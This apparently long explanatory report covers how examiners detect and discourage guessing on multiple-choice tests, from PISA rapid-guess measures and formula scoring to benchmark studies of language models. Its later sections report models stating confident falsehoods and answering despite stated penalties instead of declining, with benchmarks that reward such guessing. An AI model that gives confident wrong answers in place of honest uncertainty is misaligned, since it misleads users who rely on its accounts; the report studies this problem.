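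The latest PISA figures use a slightly different measure, "hasty reading", which counts answers that were wrong and much faster than expected, according to Politis' *PISA 2025 Report Highlights Persistent Education Challenges in Cyprus*. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results* reports that hasty reading nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. Politis gives a rate of 24.9% for Cyprus. The measure leaves out lucky guesses and may include students who tried but read carelessly.

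Other evidence suggests that students were not trying less overall. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* found that the drop in performance between the first and second hours of testing had not generally widened since 2018. Students in 23 OECD countries were also slightly less likely than before to give the same response to every statement in a questionnaire, including contradictory statements about feeling lonely and making friends easily.

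### Leaving rapid guesses out of the score

*Effort-moderated scoring* removes the influence of rapid guesses on a person's estimated ability. For an item with *k* options, it uses

*P*(right) = *e* × *P*(right when trying) + (1 − *e*) / *k*

Here *e* is 1 if the answer took long enough and 0 if it was a rapid guess. For a rapid guess, the formula reduces to 1/*k*, which is the same for every test-taker. The answer therefore gives no information about ability, and the scoring program can treat it as missing.

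Wise and Kuhfeld (2020), in *Using retest data to evaluate and improve effort-moderated scoring*, tested how well this works with data from people who took an achievement test twice within a short time and were more disengaged on one occasion than on the other. Their ability had probably changed little in between. Leaving out rapid guesses removed about a third of the distortion in their scores. With higher time thresholds, which classify more answers as guesses, it removed two-thirds or more. Wise and Kuhfeld infer that some people also gave half-hearted answers at an ordinary speed. However, higher thresholds also discard quick answers from people who know the material.

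The method assumes that the items people guess rapidly on are a random selection. Suppose instead that a student knows the answers to 20 of 40 four-option items and guesses rapidly on the rest, getting 5 right. The ordinary score is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. Leaving out the guesses would raise it to 20 out of 20. An item response model would correct for some of this if the remaining items were easier, but a student who knew that rapid guesses were left out could still benefit from rushing the hard items.

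In their earlier brief, Wise and Kuhfeld recommend leaving out rapid guesses when the aim is to estimate what students know, especially across a group. They think it can be right to keep these guesses when a candidate must reach a pass mark to earn a qualification, because making an effort is the candidate's responsibility.

### Unusual patterns of right and wrong answers

Examiners can also look at which items a person got right. Someone who misses easy items but answers hard ones correctly may have been guessing. *Person-fit statistics* measure how unusual a person's pattern of answers is, given their ability and the difficulty of the items.

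In this invented example, three students each get 6 out of 10. The items run from easiest to hardest, and the second row gives the probability that a student of their estimated ability gets each one right. A 1 is a right answer and a 0 is a wrong one.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
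| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lena | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest person-fit statistic counts *reversals*, pairs of items in which the student got the easier one wrong and the harder one right. Ana has one, because she missed item 6 and got item 7 right. Lena has four, because she missed items 6 to 9 and got item 10 right. Tom has five from item 2 alone, because he missed it and got five harder items right. His mistakes on items 5, 6 and 8 add three, three and two, for a total of 13. With Tom's six right answers and four wrong ones, the maximum is 6 × 4 = 24, and the average would be 12 if they were scattered at random.

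Counting reversals treats a near miss between two similar items like a miss on the easiest item and success on the hardest. The *standardised likelihood index*, written *l*<sub>z</sub>, takes the sizes of the differences into account. Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced it in 1985. It starts from the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern:

*l* = Σ [*u* ln *P* + (1 − *u*) ln(1 − *P*)]

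Here *u* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *P* is the probability of a right answer, which can come from the three-parameter model or a simpler one. The index then compares *l* with the values expected from people who answer as the model predicts:

*l*<sub>z</sub> = (*l* − expected *l*) / standard deviation of *l*

For these ten items, the expected value is −5.05 and the standard deviation is 1.56. Tom's *l* is −9.37, so his *l*<sub>z</sub> is −2.8. If the index followed a normal distribution, only 5% of people who fit the model would fall below −1.64, so an examiner would probably flag Tom. Ana's *l*<sub>z</sub> is +1.0.

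Lena's *l*<sub>z</sub> is almost exactly 0, so her answers don't look unusual, even if she knew the first five, guessed the rest and got item 10 right by luck. A student who misread item 1 and then got items 2 to 7 right would look more suspicious, with an *l*<sub>z</sub> of −0.6.

On a short test, chance easily explains one or two surprising answers, and the normal distribution is a poor approximation. The examiner estimates ability from the same answers that the index checks, which makes the answers look more ordinary than they should. A longer test with a wide range of difficulty helps, but many examinations contain mostly items of medium difficulty, for which hardly any pattern is surprising.

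An unusual pattern can also have many causes. Tom may have joined the class late and missed the early topics, copied from a neighbour, or marked some answers in the wrong row. Suppose 20 of 1,000 students guessed heavily, and the examiner's rule flags half of them and 5% of the others. It flags 10 guessers and 49 other students, so only 17% of those flagged are guessers. The index is more useful for deciding whose answers to review, or for finding a problem in a whole group, than for cancelling one student's result.

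Neither the speed nor the pattern of answers reveals a considered guess. A student who spends a minute on an item, rules out two options and guesses correctly among the rest has answered in a normal time. If the item's difficulty suits the student's ability, the pattern of answers is normal too, and a student who knew the answer could have produced the same record.

### Asking a model under every rotation

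A language model's response time depends largely on the computer it runs on, how busy that computer is and how much text the model writes. A model also processes the whole item before answering, so a fast answer does not mean it skipped the question. But a researcher can give a model the same item many times without earlier attempts affecting later ones, which is impossible with people.

*Option rotation* checks whether a model's choice depends on the order of the options. The researcher asks a four-option item four times, moving the last option to the front before each repeat. MMBench, a 2023 benchmark of questions about images, calls its version CircularEval and counts an item as solved only if the model is right under every rotation. A model that guesses blindly has a (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, chance of solving a four-option item. With two options and two rotations, the chance is still 1 in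 4.

A blind guesser does equally badly if the order stays the same. Rotation makes a difference when a model favours a position:

| How the model answers | Right once | Right four times, same order | Right under all four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 25% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Always picks A | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Rules out two options, then guesses afresh | 50% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
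| Always picks the longest option, which is right on 40% of items | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Knows the answer, but slips one time in ten | 90% | 66% | 66% |

The second row assumes that A is the right answer to a quarter of the items. Rotation eliminates these successes because A is right under only one of the four orders. It does not catch a model that always picks the longest option, because the model will pick the same text wherever it appears. A memorised answer, or a misconception that happens to give the right answer, can also produce a correct response in every order. Detecting those requires other changes to the item, such as new wording or different numbers. Some items cannot be rotated without rewriting, for example if one option is "both A and B".

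The drop in score can still be informative. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, it should average 70% with the options in one order and about 60.2% under rotation. If it scores 45% under rotation instead, blind guessing cannot explain the whole drop. The model may sometimes be giving wrong answers to questions it knows, or its choices may depend on the order of the options.

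Such a preference for a place or letter is called *position bias*. It can raise or lower a score. If B is the right answer to 40% of the items and a model picks B whenever it is unsure, it gets about 40% of those items right instead of the 25% expected from random guessing. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 language models in 2023 and traced much of the preference to the option letters rather than the order of the options. A researcher can separate the two effects by changing the letters while leaving the options in place.

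### Reading the model's probabilities

Before writing each piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Some models let researchers read these probabilities, which allows a more direct check for guessing. If the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" after a multiple-choice item are 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, the model has little basis for its choice, even if A happens to be right. A probability of 0.97 for A shows that the model strongly prefers A but doesn't show why.

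Rotating the options as well helps to separate a preference for an answer from a preference for a letter. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.55 and each of the other three letters 0.15, whichever options they label. Over four rotations, each option appears once under each letter, so its average probability is (0.55 + 3 × 0.15) / 4 = 0.25. The model has no preference among the options, although in any single ordering it would seem to favour one answer.

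A model's probabilities are a good estimate of how often it is right only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 are correct. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model was well calibrated on a set of academic questions before the final stage of training and less so afterward. Even with good calibration, a probability of 0.5 could mean that the model has narrowed the options to two or that it is following an unreliable cue.

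Many companies do not let outsiders see these probabilities. The probabilities can also mislead when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Once the model has written "so the answer must be C", the probability of the letter C will be close to 1, even if the reasoning contained a guess. A researcher can instead generate the whole response many times and count the final answers. If the model reaches C in 11 of 20 responses and B in the other 9, its choice was much less certain than any single response suggested.

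## Scoring rules that discourage guessing

Examiners cannot reliably tell which correct answers were lucky guesses, so many have tried to reduce the benefit of guessing. The oldest method is to take marks off for wrong answers.

### Subtracting marks for wrong answers

*Formula scoring* uses the know-or-guess model, which takes off a third of a mark for each wrong answer on four-option items. With *C* options, the deduction is 1/(*C* − 1) of a mark:

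formula score = *R* − *W* / (*C* − 1)

Here *R* is the number right and *W* the number wrong, and blanks score zero. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives the example of a student with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank on a 50-item test with five options. Under the formula, the 12 wrong answers imply 15 blind guesses, 3 of them right, so the score is 25 − 12/4, or 22.

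Under formula scoring, a blind guess earns nothing on average, but luck still matters. About 2.6% of people who guess on all 40 items of a four-option test get 16 or more right, which gives them at least 16 − 24/3 = 8 points without knowing any of the answers. If nobody leaves a blank, formula scoring ranks candidates in the same order as the number of right answers. With *N* items, *C* options per item and *R* right answers, the score is (*CR* − *N*)/(*C* − 1), which depends only on *R* because *N* and *C* are the same for everyone.

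Formula scoring can reduce the effect of luck only by persuading students to leave items blank, but they would often do better to guess. Suppose a student can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option items and guesses among the other three. The student can expect 5 right and 10 wrong, for a gain of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points. On an item with *C* options, a guess among the *m* remaining gains (*C* − *m*) / [*m*(*C* − 1)] points on average, which is above zero if the student has correctly ruled out any option. A student who has mistakenly ruled out the right answer loses marks by guessing.

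Early instructions told candidates not to guess. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis pointed out that people who ignored this advice would tend to outscore equally able people who followed it. Later instructions usually encouraged candidates to guess once they had ruled out an option. According to Frary, research has generally found little benefit or harm from formula scoring.

Lord, who thought the know-or-guess assumption implausible, still found formula scoring "clearly superior" under a different one. He assumed that people leave blank only those items on which they would otherwise guess at random. If the student with 13 blanks had to answer everything, 2.6 of those guesses would succeed on average, making 27.6 right in total. The actual number would vary from one attempt to the next, with a standard deviation of √(13 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 1.4. In general,

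number right = *N*/*C* + [(*C* − 1)/*C*] × formula score + luck on the blanks

For this student, the first two terms are 10 + 0.8 × 22 = 27.6. Their sum ranks people exactly as the formula score does, so counting right answers adds only noise. The argument works if Lord's assumption is true. But Frary cites studies in which people returned to items they had left blank and did better than chance, so they had partial knowledge of some of those items.

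### Setting a threshold for answering

A larger penalty can discourage people from answering unless they are fairly sure. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L*. Someone with a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

from answering. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above a threshold *t*, the examiner sets

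*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A person who is 75% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. At 80% the expected gain is 0.2, and at 70% the expected loss is 0.2. Formula scoring is the special case in which *t* is 1/*C*. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that a 2025 preprint mistakenly printed a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. With that penalty, the expected score for answering is positive above 67%.

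Examiners can present the same choice in different ways:

| Rule for a 75% threshold | Right | Blank | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Reward for leaving a blank | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Threshold subtracted from every answer | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the last form, in which the expected score for answering is *p* − *t*. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

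All three rules favour the same decisions, but only for people who can judge their own chances. A student who feels 90% sure but is right 60% of the time will answer too often and lose marks. The score then depends partly on how well students judge their own knowledge. A test for doctors should arguably measure this too, but it is harder to justify in a test of whether a child understands fractions.

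### Marking confidence, elimination and second tries

An examiner learns very little about partial knowledge from a blank answer, so some schemes require more than a single choice. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) adapted six schemes from education for language models. The table below shows five of them, along with ordinary scoring, applied to a four-option item. The last column gives the average score that someone with no knowledge can get, as a share of the maximum.

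| Scheme | Points | Score without knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Number right | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 25% |
| Negative marking (formula scoring) | 1 if right, −1/3 if wrong, 0 if blank | 0% |
| Confidence-based marking | Low confidence: 1 or 0; medium: 2 or −2; high: 3 or −6 | 8% |
| Elimination | 1/3 for each wrong option crossed out, but 0 in total if the right one is crossed out | 33% |
| Elimination with a penalty | 1/3 for each wrong option crossed out, −1 for the right one | 0% |
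| Answer until correct | 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 for success on the first, second, third or fourth try | 50% |

In *confidence-based marking*, a student whose probability of being right is *p* has an expected score of *p* for low confidence, 4*p* − 2 for medium and 9*p* − 6 for high. Medium becomes the best choice when *p* passes 2/3, and high when it passes 0.8. A student who is right 60% of the time averages −0.6 per item by always claiming high confidence and +0.6 by always claiming low.

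*Elimination scoring* gives credit for narrowing the options. On a four-option question, a student who crosses out only two wrong options earns two-thirds of a mark. If there is a penalty for crossing out the right answer, crossing out an option raises the expected score only when that option has less than a 1 in 4 chance of being right. Without the penalty, a student who knows nothing can cross out two options at random and average one-third of a mark, more than they would average by guessing under ordinary scoring.

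*Answer-until-correct* scoring, as with the scratch-off answer sheets that Merrel and colleagues studied, also gives credit for partial knowledge. But it doesn't discourage guessing, and someone who knows nothing can score 50%. In the sixth scheme, *personal point allocation*, test-takers assign a probability to every option and are scored on the squared distance from the truth. Someone who has no idea which of four options is right does best by giving each one 25%.

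*Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compared elimination with negative marking and found that average grades did not rise with elimination. Students did leave fewer blanks. On average, the share of students leaving at least one blank was 28.3% lower with elimination, and the proportion of answers left blank fell by 5.3%. Some of this is built into the method, since a student who would have left an item blank can now cross out a single option.

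### Penalties and willingness to take risks

The main objection to penalties is that they reward willingness to gamble. Suppose two students can each narrow 12 four-option items to two options. One guesses on all 12 and can expect 6 right and 6 wrong, for a formula score of 4. The other leaves them blank and scores 0. They know the same amount, so the difference in their scores is construct-irrelevant variance.

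*Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* tested this with practice questions from an American history exam. Everybody answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When there was a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with equal knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

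Chile later removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance examination. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that the change reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed gender gaps in scores, mainly among high performers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. This evidence comes from a real, high-stakes examination rather than a laboratory test. The larger effect among high performers is plausible, because they are more likely to have useful partial knowledge of the questions they skip.

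Akyol, Key and Krishna, in *Hit or Miss*, modelled how students decide whether to answer questions on Turkey's university entrance examination. They found that women and students of high ability were significantly more averse to risk, but that this made little difference to their scores. They conclude that negative marking is worthwhile because it makes scores considerably more accurate. How much negative marking lowers cautious students' scores probably depends on the size of the penalty and how often they have partial knowledge.

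Rewarding blanks instead of deducting points for wrong answers does not remove the problem. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 mathematics tests. Wrong answers always scored 0, but blanks scored 0 on half the questions and 1 on the other half. Girls left more blanks than boys when blanks earned a point, which lowered their results. The gap was larger among older and more able participants.

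The SAT, an American college admissions test, used to deduct a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer on five-option questions. In 2016 the College Board dropped the deduction to encourage students to give their best answer to every question, and reduced the number of options to four. The average gain from a blind guess rose from zero to a quarter of a mark, but students no longer had to decide whether to risk answering when they were unsure.

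### Why accuracy favours models that guess

If everyone answers every question, counting only right answers doesn't measure willingness to guess. But language models can decline to answer, and they do so at very different rates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that ordinary benchmarks therefore reward *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. In November 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion instead of answering "I don't know."

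If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is therefore the better choice even with a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. That benchmark's grading instructions could still place "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

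Their clearest example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

The higher accuracy of o4-mini compared with GPT-5-mini came from more guessing rather than greater knowledge. When the prompt told both models always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

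Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers twice, compares the answers and declines if they disagree. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty of 1, without check | Score with penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
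| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A company would adopt the check if it chose models using the penalty, but not if it chose them by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the rule in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. Without the check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. They acknowledge that real users seldom state how sure they want a model to be.

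The experiment shows that accuracy can favour the wrong method, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from companies pursuing accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also trace errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, may appear only once in the training data, with no pattern to learn them from. They calculate that if 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

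Models often score poorly when wrong answers are penalized. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites an index by Jackson and colleagues that subtracts a point for each error but nothing for declining to answer. Only 3 of 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 would have done at least as well by declining every question.

### Whether the scoring scheme changes the ranking

*Check The Scoreboard* tested its six schemes on 31 models, using 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks that range from grade-school science to graduate-level subjects. It compared each scheme's ranking of the models with their ranking by ordinary accuracy. It also reworded the ordinary instructions to measure how much rewording alone changed the ranking.

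Negative marking, which penalises wrong answers and has the longest history of these methods, gave a ranking close to the ordinary one, as did confidence-based marking. Personal point allocation, answer-until-correct and both forms of elimination consistently changed the ranking more than rewording did.

Frary's algebra helps explain this, because it shows that negative marking cannot change the ranking when nobody leaves a blank. The models rarely declined to answer on the two easier benchmarks, and their stated confidence there was high, which left little variation for confidence-based marking to use. Their responses were more cautious on the hardest benchmark.

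When a scoring scheme ranks models differently, the researchers take this as evidence that it measures a different ability. The ranking could also change because some models handle unfamiliar instructions badly. Smaller models were more likely to contradict themselves, for example by crossing out the option they had chosen under ordinary scoring. To show that elimination measures a separate ability, the researchers would need to find that another measure of that ability ranks the models similarly.

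Of the scoring schemes, answer-until-correct often produced the model ranking closest to that of LLM Arena, where users vote on models' replies. This may be because those users also tell a model when its answer is wrong and expect a better one. The scheme also required the most exchanges with the models, since each wrong answer leads to another attempt.

### Telling a model the penalty

A model that is told the penalty for wrong answers should decline more questions as the penalty grows. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. Whatever the penalty, the models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is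 more than 99% certain. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong would average 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, against 0 for always declining.

The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored below zero without the consistency check. Models can also be too cautious. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of items, although the instructions set a threshold of only 10%.

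A rise in declined questions does not prove that a model is following the rule. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. With a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

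Without the extra line, the higher threshold lowered the rate by 5.5 points. One model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the items, declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. No fixed estimate of its chances of being right could justify both decisions. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, the threshold had little effect on whether they gave it. These models are much smaller than the leading ones. Two somewhat larger models responded better when given the probability, but they still barely changed how often they declined ordinary questions.

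Training a model with the penalty works better than describing the penalty to it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 1, the model's wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%, and it declined many more hard puzzles than easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it learned to decline every puzzle.

In a similar experiment on competition mathematics, training with a penalty of 10 for each wrong answer cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%. The model then declined to answer 34% of the problems, and its right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. Its average score per problem under the same penalty rose from about −0.25 to +0.35, although its accuracy alone would suggest a serious loss of ability. A single model was also trained to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, but it responded only weakly.

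An evaluator can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and accepted only answers above the threshold. Moon accepted 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon set up the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure facts, the results at 75% were worse than declining every question.

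### Items with no right option

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the right answer from each of 1,118 ten-option mathematics items and told models to decline if no listed option was valid. The scoring rule gave 4 points for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong choice. Because every remaining option was wrong, declining was the best response to each item.

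| Model | Accuracy on the original items | Declined after the right option was removed | Chose a wrong option on items it had always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

The last column covers only items that the model had solved in every repeated run, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the failures. Some failures may come from flawed items, since Kim and Jung could not be sure they had filtered out every option equivalent to the deleted answer. But flawed items would not explain why Claude Sonnet 5 chose a wrong option about twice as often as GPT-5.

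Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made little difference. This reflects less badly on the models than the results with stated thresholds, because a model that has identified every option as wrong should decline whatever the penalty. The instructions mattered more. When they included only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the items it had always solved, compared with 9.1% when they also included a warning that there might be no valid option.

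The gap was wider on 340 four-option items from a range of subjects. GPT-5-mini got 94.0% of the original items right but declined to answer only 53.5% of them when the right option was removed. Much of its success on the originals could therefore have come from choosing the most plausible option without establishing that it was correct.

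## Answer cues and questions that can be solved without being read

Students, like language models, can choose the most plausible-looking option without knowing the answer. If a question is carelessly worded, even someone who knows nothing about the subject can be led to the correct option.

### Test-wiseness

In 1965 Jason Millman, Carol Bishop and Robert Ebel defined *test-wiseness* as a person's capacity to get a high score by using the features and format of a test, or the situation in which they take it. They treated it as logically independent of knowledge of the subject. It includes sensible habits such as watching the clock, but using answer cues is the bigger problem for validity.

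The longest option is often right, because item writers add qualifications to make the correct answer strictly true. Options with "always" or "never" are often wrong, because a single exception makes them false. Sometimes only one option fits the grammar of the question, or only one differs in kind from the others. This invented item has two of these cues:

The railway bridge at Karsk collapsed in 1911 because of an

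- A. storm
- B. flood
- C. error in calculating the load on the northern pier
- D. collision with a barge

There was no such bridge, but most readers will choose C because it is the longest option and the only one that can follow "an". The writer could remove both cues by ending the question at "because of" and offering "a storm", "a flood", "a design error" and "a collision".

A few items like this can greatly raise a student's chance of passing without knowing the material. Suppose 10 of the 40 four-option items on a test have a cue that always gives away the answer. A test-wise student who knows nothing about the subject gets those 10 right and averages 7.5 on the other 30 by guessing. With a pass mark of 16, this student would pass about 80% of the time, compared with fewer than 5% of blind guessers.

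People differ in test-wiseness fairly consistently. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two 24-item tests covering six kinds of cue, including an option's length and the words it shares with the question. The 39 new medical students who took them averaged 64.1% on one and 65.7% on the other, and their scores on the two tests correlated at 0.68.

### Reading questions without the passage

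Students who haven't read the passages should do no better than chance on a reading comprehension test. *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments with 197 college students, in which students scored well above chance on SAT reading questions without the passages. Those who did better without the passages tended to have higher verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were hard without a passage tended to be hard in the ordinary test too. Katz and colleagues concluded that scores depend substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

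The Roanoke Times reported that students in Katz's tests who weren't given the passages got 38% right on the SAT then in use and 43% on a revised version, against 20% expected by chance. Adjusted for chance, those scores are about 23% and 29%. Lawrence Hecht, the College Board's senior scientist, told the newspaper that reading comprehension is a broad skill that includes understanding the wording of questions and answers. His reply is reasonable if the test is meant to measure verbal reasoning in general. It is less helpful to a college that wants to know whether an applicant can follow a long text, since students can earn some of the marks without reading one.

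The correlation with verbal SAT scores is consistent with either view. Students may use the same tricks with and without the passages, or good readers may be better at working out what a missing passage was about. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked verbally able students at eight schools how they had answered without the passages. Most often, the students chose answers that were consistent with the other questions, or pieced together the passage's main theme from the set of questions and answers. These methods also worked better than the others the students mentioned, many of which had less to do with reading.

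Education Week (1994) reports that researchers compared 350 high school juniors who had not read the passages with 10,000 students who had. The juniors did worse, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. Because the juniors were verbally able, the comparison may understate how much the passages helped.

In a 1994 commentary, Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin argued that Katz's group had exaggerated. *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the group's reply, summarises Freedle and Kostin's analysis, which used 46 passage features and 19 question features to predict each item's difficulty. The passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variation in difficulty, while the question features explained little. This is good evidence that the passages matter to students who have them, but it does not show that students need them. Because there were more passage features, they were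 also more likely to match the difficulties by chance.

Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, later found that students who haven't seen a passage guess better when it has more questions attached. This supports the students' own account, because each extra question is another clue to the passage's theme. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* found that students still did much better than chance without the passages on the revised SAT, and the researchers judged more than 60% of the items to be flawed.

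### Partial-input tests for machines

Researchers can test a language model the same way. In a *partial-input test*, they remove part of every item and measure the model's accuracy. If accuracy stays well above the guessing floor, the remaining parts contain information about the answer.

Researchers looked for such cues early on in *natural language inference*, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, groups led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak trained models on the second sentences alone. The models did much better than chance, even though the task requires comparing both sentences, partly because words such as "not" appeared especially often in second sentences that contradicted the first.

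Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, looked for words that signal the correct option in two multiple-choice reading datasets. In RACE, which comes from school examinations, options containing "and", "above" or "may" were correct far more often than the one time in four expected by chance. "Above" probably came from options such as "all of the above". The researchers also trained models on questions that could be solved either from such cue words or by choosing the option that shared the most words with the text. The models relied more on the cue words.

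Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a direct equivalent of the SAT experiment in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They removed the passages from 3,972 four-option questions in QuALITY, a benchmark of long texts. At least two of the three models tested still chose the correct answer on 49.7% of the questions, compared with 15.6% expected from guessing. On RACE, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96.3% of questions correctly with the passages and 67.4% without them.

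### Options without the question

The most severe version removes the question and leaves only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four open models on three benchmarks. The models saw a few worked examples in the prompt but had no training for the task. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, they scored higher than they would have by always picking the most common answer letter. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the ending of a short description. LLaMA-2 got 58.5% right, 33 points above that baseline. People wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped.

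The researchers then tested three explanations. To check for memorised answers, they gave the models the question with four blank or identical options, and accuracy was almost never above the baseline. Next, they showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On two of the benchmarks, the models did worse than when they saw all four options together, so they were probably comparing options, as a student does when looking for the odd one out. Finally, the researchers asked the models to guess the missing question and answer it. In 43 cases, LLaMA-2 guessed a question that one of the options could answer and picked the right option. In 42% of these cases, the guessed question had the same meaning as the real one.

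Training a model on the options raises accuracy further. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right option without seeing the question, and tested it on items that it had not seen in training. The last column below applies the usual adjustment for chance:

| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Options only | Adjusted for chance |
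|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (cleaned version of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Several of these benchmarks were meant to improve on earlier ones. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the number of options per item from four to ten. This made blind guessing less successful, but the adjusted score from the options alone rose from 19% to 34%. Turner and Kurzeja had shown that picking the odd one out worked well on the original TruthfulQA, so a new version gave each question a single wrong option. The trained model still got 83% of those questions right.

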